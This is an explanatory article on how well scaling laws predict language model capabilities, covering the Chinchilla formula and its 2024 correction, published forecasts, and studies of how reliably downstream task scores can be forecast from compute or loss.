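# Can AI capabilities be predicted from scaling laws alone? What tool use, scaffolding and test-time compute do to the forecast

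## What scaling laws predict, and what the forecast assumes beyond them

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Developers use them to plan very expensive training runs. Forecasters and some lawmakers often go further and treat training computation as a guide to what the finished system can do.

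Scaling laws alone cannot predict an AI system's capabilities. They forecast prediction error well, at least near the range in which researchers fitted them. They predict scores on particular tasks much less reliably, and they have no term for the tools, software and extra computation that people add after training.

### Loss, training compute and the stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average error of these predictions. Researchers compute it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 1.94 nats means the model gave the true next token a probability of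 about 14 percent, on a geometric average. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a writer may put "big" or "large" in the same place for no reason that the earlier words reveal.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The first and traditionally largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. The classic scaling laws describe only this stage. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which continues training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which an automatic or human grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

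### The formula, and one example worked through

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, so long as the other two were not the bottleneck. Under a power law, every doubling of the input changes the output by the same factor, so the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that with exponents this small, large multiples of compute reduce loss only modestly.

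The version in widest use came two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

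Compute enters through a second, simpler relation:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derived the six by counting operations. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models of several sizes, and this estimate was within about 10 percent of their count each time.

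The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The size penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly so that the model and the dataset are each about 3.2 times larger, the predicted loss drops to about 1.86.

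Ten times the compute reduces the loss by less than 4 percent and raises the average probability of the true next token from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. Nobody could tell from either number whether the model can write a working program, pass a law exam or book a flight.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in capability, as Chinchilla shows. It was trained with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but it had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and about 1.94 for Chinchilla, a gap of less than 0.06 nats. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher, which was a large gain at the time. The formula cannot predict that gain because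 it does not include exam scores.

### How firm the fit is

The law is less settled than the example suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any new compute into bigger models, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, and Chinchilla's results supported this. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which understated how well short runs could do, and partly to its use of very small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that identifies further causes, including whether researchers count the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

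Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that two of their own equations would contradict each other at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days of training compute (about 9 × 10^23 FLOP), though they warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla was trained with close to that amount.

The 2022 constants also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, refitted the constants, and found that the 2022 values did not match the data. One reason was rounding. The 2022 paper's text gave β as 0.28 when the underlying value was 0.2849, which was enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The other reason, confirmed by one of the 2022 paper's lead authors, was that the optimiser, the program that searches for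 the best constants, had stopped too early. This also made the error bars so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it would take about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

Their own constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The worked example below uses these values and always splits compute evenly between model size and data.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
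|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| No limit | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two sets of constants nearly agree close to the original data but diverge further from it. At a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.78, which is lower than the 2024 constants allow for any model. The 2024 floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the best estimates conflict, but this doesn't prove that one is wrong. Halving the part of the loss above the floor, E, takes roughly 90 times the compute under the 2022 constants and 50 times under the 2024 constants.

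The correction left the practical advice of about 20 training tokens per parameter unchanged and gave it more support. The faulty constants implied about 70, but the 2024 constants give about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and the estimates from the 2022 paper's two other methods.

Such slips remained in one of the field's most cited formulas for two years, which suggests that scaling laws are hard to fit correctly. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) devotes a section, with a toy simulation, to the difficulty of fitting them in practice, and describes their core purpose as deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. Lourie and colleagues tested one source of error. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million, varying how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they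 tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Even then, they caution, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

The formula itself is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that had lower error than Chinchilla's in most of its tests of extrapolation. In one test at the far end of the range, its error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's, but in another the two errors were almost equal. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) departs further from Chinchilla. It considers what happens when a developer runs out of fresh text and has to train on the same text repeatedly. Its law adds one term for overfitting, the harm done by too much repetition, and another for combining several models. Extrapolated to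 5 trillion tokens of text and 10^29 FLOP, the law calls for about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule.

Developers also depart from the Chinchilla rule on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because each answer then costs less. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens uses the same training compute as Chinchilla but takes a tenth of the computation to run, and the 2022 constants give it a loss of 1.96, barely worse than Chinchilla's.

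Scaling laws are still useful because they let developers estimate a result before building the model, and few kinds of engineering allow that. The researcher Sam Bowman, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), called such precise prediction "a powerful tool for driving investment", since a team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence in the outcome. But *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the formula a "local empirical model", and it is most reliable for training runs similar to the ones it was fitted to.

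### Three steps from compute to capability

A forecast that starts from training compute and ends with what AI systems will be able to do has to pass through three steps.

1. Compute to loss: a given amount of training compute produces a predictable loss.
2. Loss to task score: a given loss produces a predictable score on downstream tasks, meaning tests of something people want done, such as answering questions or writing code.
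3. Task score to deployed performance: a score on a test predicts what a system achieves in use, with whatever software, tools and computing time its users give it.

Each step can fail while the other two hold. Only the step from compute to loss is a scaling law in the original sense, and it has the strongest record of the three. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's final loss before the training run ended. Predictions of loss fail mainly because of bad constants, careless tuning, repeated data or extrapolating too far beyond the fitted range.

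The link from loss to task score is weaker because loss is an average over all the tokens in a body of text, and most of them are easy or irrelevant to any given task. A model can improve on the average without improving on the few tokens that decide whether a proof is valid. Tests can also magnify small changes, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in scores. If a task takes 50 moves in a row and gives no credit unless every one is right, a model that gets each move right 95 percent of the time will complete about 8 percent of such tasks, while one that is right 99 percent of the time will complete about 60 percent.

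From the start, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on relevant language tasks, and they warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". *How scaling changes model behavior*, in the newsletter Interconnects, raises the same problem from a practitioner's perspective. Even when the trend can be extrapolated successfully, it is unclear how that signal translates into behaviour.

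A good argument for forecasting from loss rests on a 2025 finding, which Lourie and colleagues rely on, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. If so, loss does contain the information needed to predict capabilities, and the difficulty is working out how the two are related. But rival companies train on different text, and each company changes its text from one model to the next, so a forecaster who compares models across the industry is seldom comparing models trained on the same data. Even when the data is the same, the finding doesn't show what a model with a loss nobody has yet reached will be able to do. Post-training can also raise a model's scores without changing its pre-training loss.

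Forecasts most often leave out the step from task score to deployed performance. N and D are fixed when pre-training ends, but what people do with the model afterwards can change its results a good deal. Four terms cover most of what they do.

Tool use means letting a model operate other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code, and read the results. A model that is poor at long multiplication can do it well with a calculator.

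A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. Users are effectively working with a different system when the scaffold changes, even if the model stays the same.

Test-time compute is the computation that a finished model uses on a task, for example by reasoning at length before it answers or by trying many answers. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering, depend on it heavily. By the counting rule above, a model of Chinchilla's size uses about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP on 100,000 tokens of reasoning (leaving aside some extra computation for long texts), or about one forty-millionth of its training compute. That can still be a thousand times what a brief answer takes, and it does not change N, D or C. By the end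 of 2024, forecasters' attention had shifted towards test-time compute. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, reported a new dominant narrative in which "model scaling is dead" and inference scaling, another name for adding test-time compute, had replaced it.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better instructions, further fine-tuning or a more suitable scaffold. It matters for measurement as much as for use, because readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testers did not try very hard.

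An exam score may also overstate how well a system does office work when instructions are incomplete and nobody has written down the right answer.

### Forecasts that relied on the assumption

Three well-known forecasts, all made before the current generation of systems, show how people have dealt with these steps.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The estimates used six reference points, called biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which Cotra put at about 10^24 FLOP, less than twice Chinchilla's training compute. The highest was the computation of all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.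 Cotra combined the anchors with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to reach a median date of around 2050, then revised it to around 2040 in 2022. Cotra acknowledged in the report that the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude and that the technology might not arrive when the compute becomes affordable, because a shortage of suitable training data or environments could delay it or another approach could get there sooner. In terms of the three steps, the forecast went more or less straight from compute to capability and treated the amount of compute required as the main uncertainty.

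In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI tried to make a forecast from the scaling law without relying on biology. Their "Direct Approach" uses the part of the loss above E, which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a human's. In the worked example with the 2022 constants, this is about 0.25 nats per token. The judge needs about 4.6 nats of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 19 tokens. If the model is trained with ten times the compute, the judge needs about 26. They reasoned that if a model's text could pass for an expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper, then the model could do the intellectual work of writing one, and they used the Chinchilla law to estimate the compute required. They also allowed for human judges needing much more text than an ideal one.

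They offered the result as an upper limit, because developers may find easier ways to get useful work than perfect imitation, and they acknowledged that it extrapolated the law far beyond the available data. The method is an ingenious way to estimate capability from loss without using a benchmark, but it is very sensitive to E. Both authors later worked on the 2024 re-estimate, and with those constants the judge in the example needs 29 tokens and then 44.

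In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress in factors of ten of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms. He expected roughly five such factors, a 100,000-fold increase, in the four years to the end of 2027, and argued that a system able to do the work of an AI researcher by then was strikingly plausible. He separately considered "unhobbling", or changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer working memory. Aschenbrenner conceded that these gains were harder to quantify than those from compute and algorithms, that the error bars on the whole exercise were large, and that a shortage of training text might stall progress. Others had tried to estimate how much more training compute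 would have produced the same gains as unhobbling. Aschenbrenner mostly left their size unspecified, so he had no curve to extrapolate for the step from task scores to deployed performance.

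## GPT-4 and Llama 3: forecasts made before training ended

Cotra, Barnett, Besiroglu and Aschenbrenner were forecasting systems that other people would build years later. A developer is in a better position to forecast because it can train a series of small models with the method it plans to use for the large one, measure them, and extrapolate over months instead of decades. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta for Llama 3 in 2024. Their results are the strongest evidence that training compute can predict what a model will be able to do.

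### GPT-4: first the loss, then the code

GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave the same way at every size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions OpenAI made to test them.

One prediction was of the final loss. OpenAI trained smaller models with GPT-4's methods, none of them using more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted this curve:

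L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute and c is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula. The term aC^b shrinks as compute grows, so b is negative. The formula has no separate terms for parameters and data, which is reasonable only if every model in the series divides its compute between them in a consistent way. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but it gave no figure for the error.

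In 2026 the Marin project forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and registered the forecast in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation page for one of the smaller models. The extrapolation is shorter than OpenAI's, but outsiders can check it because the models and the data behind the plots are public.

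OpenAI's other prediction was about code. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises. A model writes a function for each one, and automatic tests check whether it works. The pass rate on an exercise is the share of the model's attempts that pass. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

E_P is the average over a chosen set of exercises, P, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as pass rates drop, so it behaves much like a loss.

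Taking logarithms of pass rates before averaging them makes slow progress visible. When a model's pass rate on a hard exercise rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, its ordinary average score hardly moves, but its mean logarithm rises as much as if the pass rate had gone from 1 in 10 to certain success. However, people read the ordinary average in a results table, not the mean logarithm. Suppose a model passes one exercise 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. Its ordinary average is 50 percent, but its mean logarithm is −1.2, the same as if it passed both exercises 30 percent of the time. Many combinations of pass rates share that mean logarithm but have different ordinary averages, so even a perfect forecast of the mean logarithm doesn't determine the ordinary average.

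The method also fails when a pass rate is zero, because zero has no finite logarithm. A single exercise that one small model never solved would make the fit impossible, so OpenAI used only exercises and models for which every model solved every exercise at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training was complete. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI didn't explain this exception, but it did note that performance on a single exercise sometimes gets worse with scale. Where pass rates are already close to 100 percent, a few such exercises could be enough to pull the average below the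 prediction.

The 15 missing exercises matter because they are the closest thing in HumanEval to an ability that small models lack, and a major reason for making these forecasts is to warn of such abilities. OpenAI supposed that the same power law held for these exercises, but their pass rates are so low that they are difficult or impossible to estimate. It also did not report forecasts for harder coding tests. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval, against 48.1 percent for its predecessor GPT-3.5, but solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode.

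OpenAI also published a case where extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one such task, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome, and must judge whether the bet was sensible given the odds, even though the outcome went against them. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

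In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on a set of multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. This supports forecasts based on pre-training, because a good forecast of the pre-trained model's average score on those exams was also a good forecast of the released model's.

### Llama 3: from compute to likelihood to accuracy

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast multiple-choice scores. These scores are hard to extrapolate directly because small models do little better than guessing, so Meta first predicted a quantity that changes more smoothly with scale. The paper's example is ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

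Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and then made two fits.

1. Compute to likelihood. Meta fitted a straight-line relationship between training compute and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer. This is a loss measured only on the right answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 20 percent, the value is 1.6, and at 40 percent it is 0.9. It can improve while the model is still choosing the wrong option.
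2. Likelihood to accuracy. Meta fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the level of guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The small models covered only part of this curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was far bigger than any of them.

Meta made the forecast by putting the flagship's planned compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP into the first fit and the resulting likelihood into the second. The flagship, with 405 billion parameters, did slightly better than predicted. Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" but, like OpenAI, gave no number for the error.

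Meta described the extrapolation as covering more than four orders of magnitude, but the flagship used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in the first fit, which is a little over three and a half orders. The second fit required a much shorter extrapolation, since the largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. Meta had trained Llama 2 on different data and with a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which could have made the second fit inaccurate but apparently did not.

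ARC Challenge scores were also easy to forecast by then. After post-training, the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 83.4, 94.8 and 96.9 percent. Near the top of a sigmoid, even a large error in the likelihood barely changes the predicted accuracy. A correct forecast for GPQA, a harder science test on which the largest model scored 51.1 percent, would have been more impressive, but Meta's report doesn't include one.

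ARC Challenge is not always easy to predict either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the early part of a 7-billion-parameter model's training run to forecast its later accuracy on the test. The typical error was 13 percentage points for a curve based on the model's loss, 7 for one based on the number of training steps, and 2 for a substitute measure designed for the purpose.

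### Ladders, direct fits and repeated attempts

Researchers with smaller budgets have since made similar forecasts and published their errors. In 2024 the OLMo project, which develops open language models, trained a "ladder" of small models to forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Like Meta's method, OLMo's had two steps, but it used parameter count and training tokens as separate inputs instead of total compute. The forecasts were within 2 points for both models on four tasks, but missed by 6.9 points on average on the other four. Scores on those four also varied considerably between neighbouring checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, so some of the error came from noise in the scores being predicted. Ladders with fewer models and less compute gave worse predictions.

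A team at Apple then asked whether the middle step was needed at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 62.5 percent on a four-option test, Q is one half. Ten times the compute then raises the score to about 73 percent, and another ten times raises it to about 82 percent.

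Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes the larger errors to the second step amplifying any error made in the first. That is a fair criticism of two-step forecasts in general, but a factor of 6.7 is far smaller than Meta's 3,800, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better at that distance. The team also dropped any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and found that fits were unreliable below an amount of compute that differed from test to test.

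These laws mostly assume that the model gets one attempt. For HumanEval, the Apple team added the number of attempts, k, as a second variable and predicted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The extended law predicted held-out results with an average error of 2.8 points, and models with more training compute gained more from extra attempts.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked at repeated attempts more closely. Generative evaluations are tests in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The team used Pythia, a family of eight open models, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Its law has the same shape as OpenAI's loss curve:

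−log(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

All three constants depend on k. On GSM8K, going from one attempt to 10,000 raised the exponent α from about 0.12 to 0.375, so each increase in training compute improved results more. It also cut E₀ from about 2 to zero. With E₀ at 2, no amount of training compute would raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14 percent, but this ceiling disappears with a hundred or more attempts. The curve from training compute to score therefore differs for each amount of test-time compute, and a forecaster who doesn't know how many attempts users will allow cannot tell which curve applies. It is also risky to read too much into the fitted constants. Llama 3's flagship scored 96.8 percent on GSM8K, so the 14 percent limit comes from the Pythia fit and its training data, not from the difficulty of the problems.

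Schaeffer and colleagues tested their forecasts by predicting the performance of the Pythia checkpoint trained with the most compute from checkpoints trained with less. With 1 or 100 attempts, this worked only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was a factor of about 30. Another of their laws replaced compute with the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution. Its constants were stable even when fitted to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were no better overall. To use it before training, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for the new model.

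The Delphi models give the clearest comparison between forecasting loss from compute and forecasting scores from loss, because researchers have done both for the same training run. The loss forecast was off by 0.2 percent. The finished model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, 12 points more than a standard scaling law predicted, even when the fit included models trained with a tenth as much compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the small models' scores. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP solve only 0.5 to 2 percent of the problems, which leaves almost no trend to extrapolate. In another model family, a standard law fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score of nearly 100 percent on problems from the AIME mathematics competition for a model that scored 12 percent.

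The researchers address this by giving models varying amounts of help on the test. They show the model part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with some words masked, or blend its choice of each next token with that of a stronger "teacher" model. Even weak models then score above zero. The researchers fit accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, and use the fitted value at zero help as the forecast. With the teacher method, models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP were enough to forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

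This is an advance in predicting task scores from loss, and it suggests that small models contain more information about large ones than their raw scores show. But with one training run at each budget, the Delphi forecasts were off by an average of 10.2 points, and the error fell to 3.3 points only after van Adrichem and colleagues trained more models and averaged repeated runs. The hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem, which becomes harder to supply as the problems approach the limits of what people can solve.

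### Why outsiders cannot simply copy the method

OpenAI and Meta each forecast the performance of one of their own models, built with the same methods as their smaller ones. A law fitted to one company's models predicts another company's models poorly. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to 12 variants of two Llama 2 models, with terms for training compute and prompt length. The prompts contained up to 511 worked examples. They then applied the law to five other models. In the table, a plus sign means that the model did better than the law predicted.

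| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Meta | 8.2 × 10^23 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 3.8 × 10^22 | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | 2.4 × 10^22 | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | 4.0 × 10^23 | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Google | 2.0 × 10^24 | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

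The average error is 1.9 points for the remaining Llama 2 model and 6.8 points for the other companies' models. The largest error, 26 points, is for a model trained with less compute than any in the fit, so extrapolating to higher compute can't explain it.

Training data matters as much as the developer. When Krajewski's team replaced its mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of web pages, the models' scores on code and maths fell to chance, although the compute budgets covered much the same range. Scores on eight other tests still followed the law. Small additions of data can matter too. Meta found that adding the GSM8K training problems to the last phase of pre-training raised its 8-billion-parameter model's result on that test by 24 percent but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter one. Meta left such problems out of its final data, but OpenAI had included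 some of them in GPT-4's. An outsider who compares the two companies' GSM8K scores against compute is therefore also comparing models that were prepared differently for the test.

Developers also choose what to forecast. OpenAI picked a measure that changes smoothly, then left out the exercises where that measure couldn't be estimated. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks and finds that some improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. Predictions from standard S-shaped laws were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.0 for a neural network trained to predict the curves. A re-analysis of 46 tasks, discussed next, indicates how often scores follow a simple trend.

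The successful forecasts all covered a model answering by itself, without tools or a scaffold, mostly straight after pre-training. Meta added tool use to Llama 3 during post-training and reported strong improvements in coding and reasoning at the same stage. Its ARC Challenge forecast, made before pre-training began, could not include those gains. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change scores enough to require a different scaling law.

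Outsiders often lack the basic inputs for a forecast. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and scaled the horizontal axis of its plots so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see that the forecast worked, but they can't place the next model on the same axis. Open models are more helpful, but few families are suitable. Schaeffer's team used Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters, because it knew of no other public family with enough sizes and checkpoints and a known number of training tokens for each. Most researchers can't afford to train a new series, and *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that a typical open family has three to five scales, too few for a reliable fit.

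The workaround proposed there is to pool about a hundred public models from many developers and look for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences in their test scores. Those factors can predict performance on some reasoning and agent tasks where compute alone is a poor guide. But they come from the scores of finished models, so a forecaster who knows only an unreleased model's compute budget still has to guess how efficiently its developer will turn that compute into scores.

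## A re-analysis of 46 tasks: how often scores follow the curve

OpenAI and Meta each chose which scores to forecast, so their successes don't show how often the same approach would work on other tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used another team's published results for many small models to examine how scores on 46 tasks changed as the models' loss fell. Scores on 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve.

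### An accurate average made of inaccurate parts

The results came from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three large text collections: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. To get from loss to score they fitted this formula:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, L is its loss on a sample of C4, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term e^(−γL) grows and the error rate drops. The error rate forms a straight line when plotted against this term, which is why researchers call such laws linear.

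Experiments that took a three-hundredth of the compute forecast the loss of two large runs to within 0.7 percent. The forecast of the average error rate over 17 tasks also worked well, although it needed larger experiments, with a twentieth of the compute. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The table shows how far off each forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter models was, as a percentage of the true error rate. For example, an entry of 25 could mean that the forecast error rate was 50 percent and the true rate was 40 percent.

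| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

An average is easier to predict because one task's unexpected rise can offset another's unexpected fall. But the near-zero error for RedPajama also depended on which models were used in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the error in the average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

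They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a full set of 46. They kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above guessing, so that the fit would capture signal rather than noise. Lourie's team re-analyzed all 46 tasks.

### Five ways to miss the curve

Lourie and colleagues sorted the 28 irregular tasks into five patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls | Problem for a forecast from small models |
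|---|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse | A better loss goes with a worse result |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling | The early trend points the wrong way |
| Noisy | It improves, but with wide scatter | The forecast is too imprecise to be much use |
| Trendless | It has no visible relation to loss | There is nothing to extrapolate |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs along an S-shaped curve | The flat part doesn't reveal when the climb will start |

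The 39 percent is a rough figure. The paper sorts tasks by the shape of their plots and gives no numerical cut-off for a good fit, so another team might classify some borderline tasks differently. Some of the irregular tasks are probably ones that Gadre's team had set aside because the small models were mostly guessing. But that can't explain all of them, because CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, passed Gadre's filter and its scores still changed direction.

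McKenzie and colleagues studied inverse scaling separately in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Through the Inverse Scaling Prize, the contest that produced the hindsight neglect task, they collected 11 datasets that show the pattern. They identified four likely causes. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions, imitate undesirable patterns in its training data, or solve an easier problem contained in the real one. The examples in the prompt may also be correct but misleading.

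Many of these declines end if the models get large enough. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on 6 of 11 prize tasks, scores fell and then recovered in larger models, as they did for GPT-4 on hindsight neglect. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every inverse trend U-shaped or flat. A forecaster who extrapolated the decline would therefore have been wrong about the larger models, and about the same models when the prompt included an example.

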